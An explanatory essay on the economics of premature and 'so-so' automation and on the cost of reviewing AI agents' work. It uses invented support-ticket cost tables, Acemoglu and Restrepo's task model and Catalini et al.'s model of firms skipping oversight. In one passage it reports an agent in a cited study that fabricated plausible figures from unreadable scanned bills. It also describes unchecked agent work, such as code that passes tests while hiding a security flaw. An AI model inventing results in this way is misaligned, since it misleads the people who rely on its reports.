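# Premature automation and the hidden cost of overseeing AI agents

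## What it costs to automate a task, and what "too early" means

Premature automation means automating a task before the machine's full cost, including the cost of checking its work and of the mistakes that checking misses, has fallen below the cost of the human work it replaces. Factory owners faced this problem with robots, and it has returned with AI systems that do office work, which cost very little to run but can cost a great deal to check. A firm that considers only the running cost will automate too soon and will probably employ too few people to oversee its systems.

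A customer opens a support ticket saying that a shop has charged her twice for the same order. A support worker reads the message, opens the order record, finds two charges, refunds one of them and writes back. The shop could instead give the ticket to an AI agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools, with limited human direction. A language model reads the message, looks up the order in the shop's database, issues the refund through the payment system and sends a reply. When this goes well, the customer can't tell the difference.

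(Usage of the word "agent" varies a lot. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, found no standard definition. OpenAI's is "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own steps and tools. For costs, the important part is that nobody approves each step, so a wrong refund can go out before any person has seen it.)

Oversight means people monitoring, checking and correcting an AI system in use, with the power to stop or overrule it. Review is the part of oversight in which people check a finished output, as when a supervisor reads an agent's proposed refund and approves or rejects it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also counts live monitoring and AI-assisted checking as oversight, on the grounds that people cannot approve every action in a long chain.

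*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment from August 2024 with 647 support workers at Taobao, Alibaba's shopping site. Each chat that the AI agent handled had a named worker who could take over at any point. Because workers couldn't watch everything, an algorithm also flagged chats that were going wrong. Of 11,069 chats that the agent handled, it finished 35% without a human stepping in. A current model would probably finish more.

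Rework is the time a person spends correcting or redoing the machine's output. Error cost is the loss from a wrong output that nobody caught, whoever bears it. The shop bears the loss if the agent refunds too much, but the customer bears it if the agent refuses a refund the shop owes and she gives up. Economists call her loss an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people other than those who decided to incur it.

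### The full cost of one ticket

With these pieces, the expected cost of an automated task is:

**a + r·v + e·[r·q·f + (1 − r·q)·L]**

The running cost a is what the firm pays for the agent to attempt the task. The firm reviews a share r of the outputs, and each review has a verification cost v, which is the cost of establishing that an output is right, including the time of someone able to tell. The agent gets a share e of its tasks wrong. Reviewers catch a share q of the errors in the outputs they review, so the chance of catching any given error is r·q. Each caught error costs f to fix, and every other error costs L.

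The cost of having a human do the task is the wage cost plus the human's error rate times L. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025), which ranks language models by the expected cost of one correct answer, counts only labour cost for human experts, on the assumption that they are nearly always right within their field. That assumption doesn't hold for support workers, and if a comparison counts only the machine's mistakes, automation will look premature more often than it is.

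The numbers in this example are invented. A human costs $6 a ticket and gets 2% of tickets wrong, and an uncaught error costs $100, so the full human cost is $8 a ticket. The agent costs $0.50 a ticket. A review catches 80% of errors, and fixing one costs $6, the same as having a person do the ticket from scratch.

The double charge is an easy ticket. The agent gets 5% of easy tickets wrong, and a reviewer can check its answer against two lines in the order record, which costs $2. The ticket would be hard if the second charge were a subscription renewal and the customer said she had cancelled by phone. The agent gets 15% of hard tickets wrong, and checking its answer costs $5 because the reviewer has to find the call and read the terms.

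| | Wage or running cost | Review | Fixes | Uncaught errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human, either ticket | $6.00 | – | – | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| Agent, easy, no review | $0.50 | – | – | $5.00 | $5.50 |
| Agent, easy, full review | $0.50 | $2.00 | $0.24 | $1.00 | $3.74 |
| Agent, hard, no review | $0.50 | – | – | $15.00 | $15.50 |
| Agent, hard, full review | $0.50 | $5.00 | $0.72 | $3.00 | $9.22 |

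The firm loses $1.22 on each hard ticket with review and $7.50 without it. But a manager who budgets by comparing $0.50 with $6 sees a saving of $5.50 on every ticket, including the hard ones.

The loss comes mostly from the $5 review. *The Checking Problem* (2026), on AI in regulated firms, argues that whether a tool saves money depends on the ratio of checking cost to production cost. When a tool copies fields out of documents, checking is so cheap that the tool saves money even if people review everything. When the work is mostly judgement, checking costs nearly as much as deciding, so the tool doesn't save money. In the example, the ratios are two sixths and five sixths.

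Higher wages don't make the agent cheaper on the hard ticket either, because reviewers earn wages too. The research firm Gartner put the median cost of a contact with a human at $13.50 in *Benchmarks to Assess Your Customer Service Costs* (2024). If the invented $6 rises to that figure, and the review and the fix rise in proportion, the human costs $15.50 and the reviewed agent costs $16.37. In *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, Esposito and Zhang (2026) model when firms automate, and they measure review and correction in hours of human labour at the same wage as the work replaced. A producer in their model uses AI only if computing plus those hours costs less than the human alone. They also assume that both methods produce equally acceptable output, so their model has no L.

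### When review pays, and when waiting pays

Reviewing one more output costs v and saves, on average, e·q·(L − f). Review is therefore worthwhile when the agent's error rate e exceeds v divided by q·(L − f), which is about 2.7% for the easy ticket and 6.6% for the hard one. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) describes a similar case in which the reviewer is an AI model. The model was told that one lookup took 3 minutes and an escaped error would cost 10 hours. A full check took nine lookups, or 27 minutes, so checking everything was worthwhile once the error rate passed 27/600, or 4.5%. At a stated rate of 5%, where checking everything was barely worthwhile, the model checked every line in 54% of its reviews. At 10% and above, it always did. A human supervisor with a long queue might not respond to the numbers as well.

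One consequence of the formula is a bit odd. Total cost changes in a straight line with r, so a firm that cannot tell its tickets apart should review all of them or none. Reviewing a fraction makes sense if something picks out the doubtful ones, which is why *The Checking Problem* tells buyers to ask whether a tool can detect its own errors before asking how accurate it is. (A firm also needs to sample some outputs just to learn what e is.)

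The hard ticket also gives "too early" a fairly exact meaning. With everything else fixed, the reviewed agent costs the same as the human once its error rate falls from 15% to about 10%, or once a review costs $3.78 instead of $5. Until then the firm should wait. If the error rate drops below 6.6%, the firm should stop reviewing hard tickets, even if it counts every loss in full. So a firm that cuts its oversight of an AI agent may be acting sensibly, depending on whether it has estimated e and L correctly.

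A firm can automate the easy tickets now and leave the hard ones to people, which is called partial automation. Suppose seven tickets in ten are easy. If the agent takes them all, with full review, the average cost is $5.38. The project looks like a success because that is far below the $8 cost of using a person, even though the agent loses money on the hard tickets. If the agent takes only the easy tickets and people keep the rest, the average falls to $5.02. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, argue that partial automation is often the cheapest arrangement in the long run, because each further step towards perfect accuracy costs more than the last. Using a model calibrated on computer vision, they estimate that individual firms could profitably automate work accounting for about 11% of exposed labour pay, most of it through partial automation.

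### How well a firm can know these numbers

The running cost should be the easiest to estimate, though prices can change. Intercom, a maker of customer-service software, charges $0.99 for each conversation that its agent Fin resolves, according to Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes*. Gartner (2026) predicts that by 2030 generative AI will cost more than $3 per resolved case, more than many offshore human agents cost, as vendors stop subsidising growth and take on harder cases. At $3, the reviewed easy ticket would still cost less than the human, at $6.24.

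The cost *a* also has to include the cost of setting the system up, spread over all the tasks it will do. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* gives the example of a bakery with five bakers, each paid $48,000 a year, who spend about 6% of their work checking the quality of ingredients. A camera system could take over those checks and save about $14,000 a year, far less than the system would cost. The same system might pay for itself at an industrial bakery.

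Error rates are harder to see. Intercom bills a Fin conversation as resolved if the customer leaves after an answer without asking for more help. Sher confirms that this includes customers who leave out of frustration, unless Fin detects the frustration and hands over to a person. Intercom reverses the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation. If the customer doesn't return, the error is never counted, so a firm that estimates e from its resolution rate will set it too low.

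Comparisons that leave out e can show very large savings. In *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025), human workers charged an average of $24.79 a task, while agents using two models of the time cost $0.94 and $2.39, a saving of more than 90%. But the agents' success rates were 32.5 to 49.5% lower than the humans'. One agent couldn't read scanned bills, so it made up plausible figures and delivered them in a spreadsheet. Today's models are much better, but the 90% figure only compares a with a wage, and according to the study, people may still have to check the work.

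The $6 figure for a fix is probably too low. Wang and colleagues found that when Alibaba's algorithm handed a worker a chat that had gone beyond the agent's abilities, the whole chat ran 19.1% longer than a comparable one that a person had handled throughout, though customers ended up about as satisfied. When it handed over a customer who was already annoyed, the chat ran 40.8% longer, the rating fell by 0.93 points on a five-point scale, and customers were 6 percentage points more likely to come back with the same problem. Workers also put less effort into those chats. The experiment also found a benefit that the formula leaves out. Workers with an agent gave more attention to the chats they still handled themselves, and ratings for those chats rose slightly.

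The remaining number, L, matters most, and it is the one a firm is least likely to know. Zellinger and Thomson (2025), in *Economic Evaluation of LLMs*, call it the "price of error", meaning the amount of money a firm would value exactly as much as avoiding the mistake. They estimate it for a medical diagnosis. A malpractice suit costs about $500,000, two thirds of suits follow a real error, and a doctor faces roughly one suit per 100,000 diagnoses. If one diagnosis in a hundred is wrong, each wrong one costs $333 on average. They conclude that for most serious work, errors will cost far more than running the model. This fits the unreviewed hard ticket, where running the agent accounts for $0.50 of the $15.50 total. But the $333 includes only lawsuit payouts and leaves out the harm to patients who never sue, so it is surely far below what errors cost everyone combined.

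### Three things people call premature

In the simplest case, the firm itself loses money. It pays $9.22 to have an AI agent handle a hard ticket and the work reviewed, when a person would have handled the ticket for $8. The whole cost appears in the firm's own accounts. This is a mistake by the firm's own standards, and it should eventually correct it with better accounting.

Some automation saves the firm money but adds almost nothing to output. Economists call this so-so automation. If the agent's full cost is $7.90 a ticket, for example, the firm gains ten cents on each ticket and the worker loses the job. This isn't premature by the definition at the start, because the agent's full cost is lower than the worker's. The objection is that so small a gain doesn't justify displacing the worker.

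In the remaining case, the firm profits because other people bear the losses from errors. If customers absorb $80 of each $100 loss, a hard ticket costs the firm $3.50 with an unreviewed agent, $6.40 with a human, and $6.82 with a reviewed agent, so the firm automates and skips the review. Counting everybody's losses, the ticket costs $15.50 instead of the $8 it would cost with a human. Better accounting of the firm's own costs would not change its decision.

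The phrase also has a separate use in development policy. In the Project Syndicate column *Developing economies should not rush AI automation*, Doumba (2026) applies it to poorer countries that adopt AI before their institutions and labour markets are ready.

Economists disagree about which of these cases is common, and they hold roughly three views. Acemoglu (2021), in *The Post-COVID World, Inequality and Automation*, argues that technological change leans too far towards automation, and on this view much of that automation is barely profitable. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, expect the cost of automating to fall much faster than the cost of verifying, until deploying unchecked systems becomes rational for each firm but harmful overall. The third, more hopeful view treats early losses as an investment in learning; Esposito and Zhang cite work by Brynjolfsson,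 Rock and Syverson on how such spending delays measured productivity gains. Choosing between these views would require knowing how much output rises when a firm automates, who pays L, and whether e and v fall faster in firms that start early than in firms that wait.

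## The case that much automation barely pays

The term so-so automation comes from the economists Daron Acemoglu of MIT and Pascual Restrepo of Yale, who argue that firms adopt a lot of it. Their favourite examples are the airline's telephone menu and the supermarket's self-checkout, where the customer now does the cashier's work. Acemoglu told Dizikes (2020), in *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, that firms that buy such systems "just reduce their costs a little bit".

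A firm can end up with a gain this small because it overestimated what the machine would bring, or because it estimated correctly and bought the machine anyway.

### Savings on paper

Mistakes in estimating what automation saves usually start with the payroll. Suppose a hypothetical company pays a clerk $50,000 a year to process invoices, then buys software that does the job for $20,000. The budget shows a saving of $30,000, or 60%. But the clerk also noticed when a supplier billed twice, and she knew which manager to ring about an odd order. Her salary paid for that checking and judgement, although nobody had listed it as part of the job.

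After she leaves, a technician spends $12,500 worth of his time keeping the software running, and purchasing staff spend $15,000 worth of theirs finding and correcting its mistakes. They already worked for the company, so their salaries don't change, and no report connects those hours with the software. The real saving is $2,500, or 5%.

Sales per worker, a common measure of productivity, would miss this too, because it rises as soon as the clerk leaves, whatever the software costs. Restrepo (2023), in *Automation*, a review of the research, warns against reading such a rise as a gain in productivity. If a firm's sales per worker rise relative to a competitor that pays the same wages, the firm has come to rely more on machines or skilled staff. Economic models can omit the same costs. Restrepo's own model treats a machine as a perfect substitute for a person within a narrow task, such as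 welding a car part. He adds in a note that real systems often need other people alongside them, such as the engineers who maintain clerical software or the women and children who tended early spinning machines.

Budgets also overlook some costs of employing people, such as recruiting and managing them, so companies can undervalue automation too. These errors should shrink with time, because a company that loses money on a machine has a reason to find out why. Elon Musk eventually admitted that fully automating Tesla's California plant had been a mistake, according to Brown's *The lure of 'so-so technology,' and how to avoid it*. Miscounting is therefore a poor explanation for a pattern that lasts decades, even if it explains a single bad purchase well. Acemoglu and Restrepo's main argument doesn't depend on miscounting, because the firms in their model know exactly what their machines cost.

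### Why a slightly cheaper machine is the worst kind for workers

In that model, making anything takes many tasks. Making a car, for example, involves designing it, buying the parts, welding them and assembling them. The firm gives each task to whichever worker or machine does it most cheaply. Automation means a machine becomes able to do a task that only people could do before.

When machines take over a task, workers lose it, which lowers the demand for their labour. This is the displacement effect, which depends on how many tasks the machines take. The task also becomes cheaper, so prices fall, customers buy more, and firms need more people for the tasks that machines still can't do. This is the productivity effect, which depends on how much cheaper the machines are than the workers.

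A hypothetical industry has 100 workers on equal pay and no other costs. A machine that can do a fifth of the work becomes available, and customers buy 2% more for every 1% that the price falls.

| | Machine 5% cheaper than the workers | Machine 50% cheaper |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who lose their tasks | 20 | 20 |
| Fall in the industry's costs and prices | 1% | 10% |
| Rise in sales | 2% | 20% |
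| Extra workers for the remaining tasks | 1.6 | 16 |
| Net loss of jobs | 18.4 | 4 |

The industry loses far fewer jobs with the better machine than with the mediocre one. If customers cared less about the price, they would spend more of their savings on other things, and more of the new jobs would appear in other industries.

Hiring by a single firm is a poor guide to automation's effect on total employment, because a firm that automates can grow by taking customers from its rivals. Dizikes reports that in French industry between 2010 and 2015, firms that adopted robots quickly hired more workers, but their competitors shed workers and total employment fell.

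Technology also creates new tasks, which restores some demand for labour. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect. By Dizikes's account, displacement in the industries they studied came to 17% of jobs from 1947 to 1987, and reinstatement came to 19%. From 1987 to 2016, displacement was about the same, at 16%, but reinstatement fell to 10%. *Automation and New Tasks* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2019) attributes the slower growth of employment over three decades to a combination of faster displacement, weaker reinstatement and slower productivity growth.

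The argument so far shows that so-so automation is bad for the workers it displaces, but not that it is bad for the economy. If labour markets are competitive, automation in this model always raises total productivity and the average wage, even if only slightly. The machine's cost is fixed and competition removes any extra profit, so the saving has to go into some workers' wages. To argue that firms automate too much, Acemoglu and Restrepo must explain how a machine can be cheap for a firm but expensive for the country.

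### Why a firm would buy it anyway

Acemoglu gave Brown four reasons companies invest in so-so technology. Some shift work onto their customers, which an airline with few competitors can do without losing many passengers. Some make a small gain and have no reason to count what their former workers lose. Others believe the hype, or accept a poor return now in the hope of learning something they can use later.

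Taxes are another reason. If a worker costs a firm $100 a day and takes home $75, the other $25 goes to the government. That $25 is a cost to the firm, but it doesn't use up any resources. A machine that costs $90 a day and is barely taxed saves the firm $10, but it uses up $90 worth of resources to replace work that the worker was willing to do for $75.

Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* that the American tax system favours automation and that this bias has grown. According to *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers*, from the think tank Tax Foundation, they put the effective tax rate on labour at 25% over 40 years, while the rate on equipment, software and buildings fell from 15% in the 1990s to about 5%. They estimate that the best mix of taxes would raise employment by 4.02%.

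One cause of the low rate on machines is bonus depreciation, which lets a business deduct the full price of equipment at once instead of over the years it is in use. The Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025) records that Congress restored the full deduction in 2025. The deduction matters less for an AI agent that a firm rents by the ticket, since the firm deducts the fee immediately, as it does wages, but taxes on labour still add to the cost of employing a worker.

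ITIF (2020), a think tank that favours technology investment, disputes the comparison of tax rates and argues that the proposed remedy, higher taxes on machinery, would slow wage growth. Tax Foundation objects that the self-checkout example leaves out what the cashiers produce in their next jobs. This second objection is a good one against a simple count of lost jobs, but it is much weaker against Acemoglu and Restrepo's later work on wages, which assumes that every displaced worker finds another job.

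That later work, Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Automation and Rent Dissipation* (2025), is about workers who earn more than they could elsewhere. Economists call the extra pay a rent. It can come from a union contract, licensing rules, or an employer who pays well to get careful work from people he can't watch. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that firms aim automation at these workers because replacing them saves the most money.

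Suppose a warehouse worker earns $27 an hour and could earn $20 elsewhere. If a machine does an hour of her work for $25, the firm saves $2. But the economy spends $25 on the machine and gets only $20 of output from her hour in another job, so it is $5 worse off. The firm gains from using the machine at any hourly price below $27, but total output rises only if the price is below $20, a saving of more than about 26%.

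In the model, losing overpaid jobs makes an economy less efficient. A firm that has to pay $27 stops hiring when one more worker would add less than $27 of output, so labour there is worth more than labour at the $20 firm. The economy already has too few people working at the $27 firm, and automation moves more of them out.

### Where the 52% comes from

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested this on American data for 1980 to 2016. They divided the workforce into 500 groups by education, age, sex, ethnicity and whether people were born in the United States. They then estimated what share of its tasks each group had lost to machines.

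They had no direct record of lost tasks, so they inferred them from the decline in labour's share of income in 49 industries. They counted only the part of that decline that went along with three signs of automation: more robots, more specialised software and more dedicated machinery. They then assigned each industry's losses to the groups that did most of its routine work. By this measure, groups with postgraduate degrees lost very little, while groups in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15 to 20% of their tasks.

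The evidence for lost premiums comes from wages within each group of similar workers. For every ten percentage points of tasks lost to automation, wages fell by about 16% near the bottom of the group and by 25 to 30% between the 70th and 90th percentiles. If automation had only reduced demand for the group's labour, everyone in it should have lost about the same percentage.

They also checked whether the groups had moved out of jobs with high premiums. Such jobs pay well for the kind of person who holds them, people who lose them take large pay cuts, and few people quit them. Their estimates of the average premium in automated jobs ranged from 19% to 45%, with a central estimate of 35%.

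A job can also pay well because it is dangerous or miserable, and automating that kind of job wastes nothing. Adjusting for job quality with a 1977 survey lowered one estimate from 37% to 28%. A harder problem is that imports or factory closures may have removed good jobs from the same groups at the same time. Acemoglu and Restrepo control for each group's exposure to manufacturing and to shrinking industries, which helps but can't completely rule this out.

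They conclude that automation explains 52% of the growth in wage inequality between these groups. Lower demand for labour accounts for 42 percentage points, and lost premiums for the other 10.

The productivity result is more striking but less certain. They estimate that the savings from automation alone would have raised total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) by 3% over the 36 years. Targeting well-paid workers cancelled 60 to 90% of that gain, leaving between 0.3 and 1.3%. American productivity rose by 30% over the same period, so nearly all the growth came from other kinds of technology.

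The arithmetic behind the 60 to 90% is short enough to check roughly by hand. With a premium of 35%, a firm pays $135 for labour that would produce $100 elsewhere. A machine that is 30% cheaper saves $40.50, and moving the worker to the other job loses $35. The loss cancels 86% of the saving. With a premium of 20%, it cancels 56%. (Their full model, which also lets displaced workers compete with everybody else, gives 90 and 60%.)

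The 30% in this calculation is an assumption. It comes from earlier work on industrial robots, and Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to all machinery and software because they have no comparable figures for the rest. If the typical saving was 50%, the calculation gives $67.50 saved against $35 lost, and only about half of the gain disappears. If it was 20%, automation made the economy less productive. The evidence that automation removed well-paid jobs is fairly strong, since several different measures support it, but the claim that it produced almost nothing in return depends on the size of the saving, which nobody has measured for most of this technology.

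### Lower output without a mistake

In a newer model, the output losses look worse, but nobody is to blame for them. *Immiserizing Automation* (Asriyan, Reichardt and Shelegia, 2026) studies jobs that people do early in a career and learn from. It shows that so-so automation of these junior jobs lowers an economy's long-run output, whereas in the standard task model with competitive markets, such automation would raise output slightly.

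Suppose a dollar earned in the first half of a career grows to two dollars by the second half, because of interest. A worker can earn $20 an hour in an ordinary job throughout her career, or she can enter a profession that pays $12 an hour in the first half, while she learns, and $36 in the second, once she is experienced. If she counts later pay at half its value, both options are worth $30, so she is just willing to enter the profession. Without the discount, she produces $48 over her career in the profession for every $40 in the ordinary job.

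Then a machine becomes available that is barely cheaper than a junior. Junior pay falls to $11, and senior pay rises to $37 because experienced people are worth more when the junior work they depend on gets cheaper. The total is still $48, since the machine saves almost nothing. But the worker now values the profession at $29.50, so she takes the ordinary job, and her lifetime output drops from $48 to $40.

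None of this shows up at first. The economy still has all the experienced people who trained before the machine came, and output rises for a while. It falls later, as they retire and fewer people replace them. (That would also leave fewer people who know the work well enough to check a machine's.)

In this model, firms count their costs correctly, workers choose the career that is best for them, and anyone can borrow against future pay. Asriyan and colleagues prove that the outcome is Pareto efficient, meaning that no policy could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. Any policy that kept junior pay up would hurt workers who are already senior, who earned $12 as juniors and now earn $37.

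The effect depends on which jobs the machine takes and how much it saves. Automating senior work has the opposite effect, because it makes the junior years relatively more attractive. If the machine is good enough, output rises whichever job it does. Asriyan and colleagues fitted a version of the model to the American economy of 1980, using estimates that robots could do 21% of junior tasks and 6% of senior ones. With a cost saving of 30%, robots raise output by 2.6%, compared with about 3.5% if people didn't move away from careers that need experience. So even in this model, the robots that American firms bought were probably good enough to be worth having. They call this a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and one of its bolder simplifications is that everyone who avoids such a career leaves the labour force.

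Industry data are consistent with this account but don't prove it. After 1980, employment fell further in industries where robots threatened junior workers more than senior ones, by about 10% for each standard deviation of that difference. The average age of workers in those industries rose, and pay grew faster over a career. Young people may have avoided those industries, but a more ordinary explanation is that firms stopped hiring juniors.

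This result only partly supports the view that much automation is a mistake. It supports the claim that marginal automation can leave a country poorer, even without wage premiums or lopsided taxes. But it also means that disappointing output doesn't prove that firms chose badly or that markets failed. To show that, a critic has to point to something specific that the firm's accounts leave out or get wrong, such as a premium, a tax or the clerk's unlisted work. Although the outcome is efficient, everyone who still enters the profession in the new long-run state is worse off than before, and they had no say in whether firms adopted the machine.

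### Do small gains stay small?

A gain from automation that is small today may be larger in ten years as machines improve. Acemoglu accepts this about self-checkout, his favourite example. He told Brown that it was slow and always getting stuck, but that in 10 or 15 years it might read a whole cart without scanning and be "really efficient".

This objection is stronger under the task model than its proponents usually make it. Once a machine has taken over a task, later improvements to it displace nobody. Acemoglu and Restrepo give the example of a better automatic drill, which raises output without moving any workers out of good jobs. If the warehouse machine's cost falls from $25 an hour to $15, the economy's loss of $5 an hour becomes a gain of $5. They also find what they call suggestive evidence that the loss of premiums was largest early in their period and weakened afterwards, as their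 theory would predict if firms automate the most overpaid jobs first.

The economy could have waited until the machine cost less than $20, so an early loss counts as an investment only if adopting the machine early helps make it cheaper. Acemoglu acknowledges that companies reason this way, listing "long-term strategy" among their motives, but he still advises them to avoid so-so technology or soften its effects. He doesn't say how to tell in advance which machines will improve enough to justify the wait.

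That leads to a second complaint, that people call a technology "so-so" after it has disappointed them. In principle, the label can be applied in advance, because Restrepo defines the saving on a task as the difference between its cost with labour and its cost with the machine, and a manager can estimate both before buying. But the complaint has some merit, because nobody estimated the saving from telephone menus before calling them so-so, and the largest study in this literature assumes the saving instead of measuring it.

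Whether automating a job makes the economy richer depends on what the displaced worker could earn elsewhere, as well as on the size of the saving. If a worker earns 35% more than they could elsewhere, replacing them with a machine that is 20% cheaper makes the economy poorer. A machine that is only 5% cheaper makes it slightly richer if the worker earns no such premium, at least if taxes don't distort the comparison and the job isn't one that people learn from. The manager has no reason to find out what the worker could earn elsewhere.

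AI agents could save a lot or barely pay. On the shop's easy support tickets, the reviewed agent was 53% cheaper than a person, and it would still save money if the support worker's wage included a 35% premium. If the agent improved just enough to break even on the hard tickets, it would be a so-so technology there, and most of the remaining potential savings would come from cutting the cost of review.

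## The case that firms skip oversight because others bear the errors

When customers bear most of the losses from errors, the shop gives its hard tickets to an AI agent and doesn't review the agent's work, even though the total cost would be lower if a person handled them. This split also affects the easy tickets, where human review is worth its cost.

Suppose again that the shop bears $20 of each $100 loss and its customers bear the other $80.

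| | Cost to the shop | Cost to customers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, no review | $1.50 | $4.00 | $5.50 |
| Agent, full review | $2.94 | $0.80 | $3.74 |

Dropping review saves the shop $1.44 a ticket and costs its customers $3.20. The missing review is the only problem with the arrangement. The shop was still right to automate, because even an unreviewed agent costs less in total than the $8 a ticket a person would cost.

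With these numbers, the shop will review easy tickets only if it bears more than $56 of each $100 loss. If it bears less than $6, it has no reason to correct an error even when somebody points it out for free, because correcting it costs $6.

Catalini and colleagues build a model of the whole economy around the problem that firms skip oversight when others bear the errors. They expect the problem to get worse as AI improves, because AI gets cheaper as computing power grows, while checking its work depends on experienced people, who take years to train.

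### Two costs and four zones

In their model, the cost of automating a task is the amount of information the task involves, divided by the product of computing power and available knowledge. Knowledge includes both a firm's private data and public information. If computing power doubles, every task costs half as much to automate.

The cost of checking the result is:

**expert's wage × delay before the truth shows ÷ expert's experience**

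The delay is milliseconds for a programming error that stops the code from running, and years for an investment in a start-up. Catalini and colleagues count the delay rather than the time spent checking because, they argue, an expert who approves something is answerable for it until the outcome is known, and her fee has to cover this. An investor might read a proposal in an hour but be answerable for her decision for years.

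Experience lowers the cost of checking because an expert can often predict an outcome without waiting for it. At the same wage, a checker with twice the experience costs half as much per check. But if she earns three times as much as the less experienced checker, each check costs 50% more.

The delay is a rough measure, though. The shop's hard ticket takes a lot of work to review even though no one has to wait for the truth, which has been on a phone recording all along.

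The model then uses two thresholds to sort all work into four zones. Firms automate a task if an agent can do it for less than a person's wage. They check the result if checking costs less than the verification budget, which is the most anyone will pay for checking.

| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| An agent is cheaper than a person | Safe Industrial Zone | Runaway Risk Zone |
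| A person is cheaper than an agent | Human Artisan Zone | Pure Tacit Zone |

According to Catalini and colleagues, chatbots and image generators caught on early because people can judge their output in seconds. Mathematical proofs and predicted protein structures are also fairly safe to hand over, since checking an answer is much easier than finding it. Handing over corporate strategy is dangerous because an agent can produce good quarterly figures long before anyone knows whether the strategy worked.

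A task's zone depends on who pays for mistakes as well as on the technology. A review is worth buying only if it saves the firm more than it costs. On the easy ticket, a $2 review saves the shop $3.76 if the shop bears the whole loss, but only $0.56 if it bears $20 of each $100 lost. The same ticket, handled by the same agent, is therefore in the Safe Industrial Zone in the first case and the Runaway Risk Zone in the second.

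The Safe Industrial Zone also contains some premature automation, because the model does not add the two costs together. The hard ticket passes both tests even when the shop bears every loss, because the agent's $0.50 is less than the $6 wage and the $5 review saves $11.28. But a person would still cost less than the reviewed agent.

Catalini and colleagues summarise the state of an economy with two numbers. The verifiable share is the share of tasks that agents can do cheaply and people can afford to check. The measurability gap is the share that agents can do cheaply minus the share that people can afford to check.

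Suppose an economy has ten equally important tasks. Agents can do six of them cheaply, people can afford to check five, and three are in both groups, so the verifiable share is 30%. The gap between the share agents can do and the share people can check is 10 percentage points. That gap understates the problem, because three of the six automated tasks, or 30% of all work, go unchecked. It is small only because people could also check two tasks that agents can't yet do, as Catalini and colleagues acknowledge. If agents became able to do all ten tasks while people could still check five, the gap would be 50 points and half of all work would go unchecked.

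### Why the gap should widen

Cheaper computing widens the gap because it lets agents do more tasks. The model also includes two ways that automation damages people's ability to keep up.

Experts learn by doing routine work, and a fixed fraction of what they know fades each year. In the long run, their experience is proportional to the total time they spend on this work and on practice in simulations. If agents take over four fifths of the routine work and no simulated practice replaces it, experience eventually falls by four fifths. At the same wage, each check then costs five times as much. Catalini and colleagues call this the Missing Junior Loop.

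Asriyan and colleagues also predict a shortage of experienced people, but in their model the shortage is efficient. In the case described here, the shortage is inefficient because people outside the firm are harmed by errors that the missing experts would have caught.

The other mechanism is the Codifier's Curse. When an expert corrects an agent, her correction becomes training data, which makes the next task cheaper to automate and helps expand what later agents can do. She could refuse the work, but another expert with much the same knowledge would probably accept the fee.

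Unchecked work does harm when agents depart from what people intended. In the model, the amount of harmful work is agents' total work, times the share that nobody checks, times the degree of that departure. If agents do 1,000 hours of work, people verify 60% of it, and the departure is 10%, the harmful part is 40 hours. Catalini and colleagues call this a "Trojan Horse" externality because the work looks fine when it arrives. One of their examples is software that passes all its tests but contains a security flaw.

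The departure grows as the measurability gap widens, and it shrinks when people spend more time steering the agents. An economy that automates more without adding oversight therefore gets more unchecked work, and the work gets worse.

### Why firms stop paying for checks

The argument uses liability to explain why a firm would refuse to buy a check that is worth buying. Liability here means all the costs to the firm of harm from unchecked work, including lawsuits, insurance premiums, regulation and damage to its reputation. The firm picks the verification budget that minimises the sum of its spending on checks and its liability for what it leaves unchecked.

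In an invented example, an agent handles 10,000 tickets, and its errors would cost $50,000 if nobody checked them. Each percentage point of tickets the firm checks prevents $500 of losses. The firm checks the easiest tickets first, so the first percentage point costs $10 to check, the second costs $20, and the fiftieth costs $500.

If the firm bears all the losses, it checks half the tickets, because beyond that a check costs more than it saves. If it bears a fifth, each percentage point of tickets checked saves it only $100, so it checks 10%. If it bears a fiftieth, it checks 1%, and if it bears none, it doesn't check any. The agent's reliability and the cost of checking are the same in every case, but the oversight budget shrinks with the firm's share of the losses.

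The optimal budget also falls when agents become more reliable, as it did for the hard ticket. It rises when the firm hands more work to agents, because that increases the firm's exposure, but only if the firm has some liability.

Competition doesn't easily reward careful firms, because customers can't see whether a shop reviews its agent's work. The shop's customers would pay $1.44 more a ticket for a review that saves them $3.20, but a careful shop can't easily charge for the review, and a careless rival can undercut its price. Catalini and colleagues compare this to a market for lemons, in which buyers can't tell good products from bad and sellers of good ones give up.

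They add that a firm that works out how to check agents also helps other firms, through better tools and shared knowledge of what goes wrong. The firm pays the full cost of this work but gets only a small part of the benefit.

If they are right, oversight should depend more on who bears the losses than on how dangerous the work is. They expect firms to keep paying expert checkers in health care, finance and defence, where a failure costs the firm a lot, and to drop them where the harm is spread thinly over many people. Even in those industries, they expect firms to check only a sample of the work, because there won't be enough experts to check all of it.

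According to MIT Sloan, Catalini thinks competitive pressure would defeat attempts to confine AI to assisting people, and that it is more realistic to build verification into how firms use AI. Part of the paper's remedy is to make firms bear more of the harm.

### Which results depend on which assumptions

Farsight's *The Slopconomy and its Alternatives*, an interview with Catalini, describes the paper as an economic model, a scenario and a warning. Catalini and colleagues don't estimate the model from data, and they call their treatment of liability a sketch. Their conclusions therefore depend on their assumptions, and some conclusions need stronger assumptions than others.

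The model's most questionable assumption is that unverified work is worthless. In the example of 1,000 agent hours, the 600 verified hours count as output and 40 of the unverified hours count as harm. The work done in the other 360 hours was what people wanted, but the model counts it as zero output because nobody checked it. Yet the shop's agent gets 95% of easy tickets right without review.

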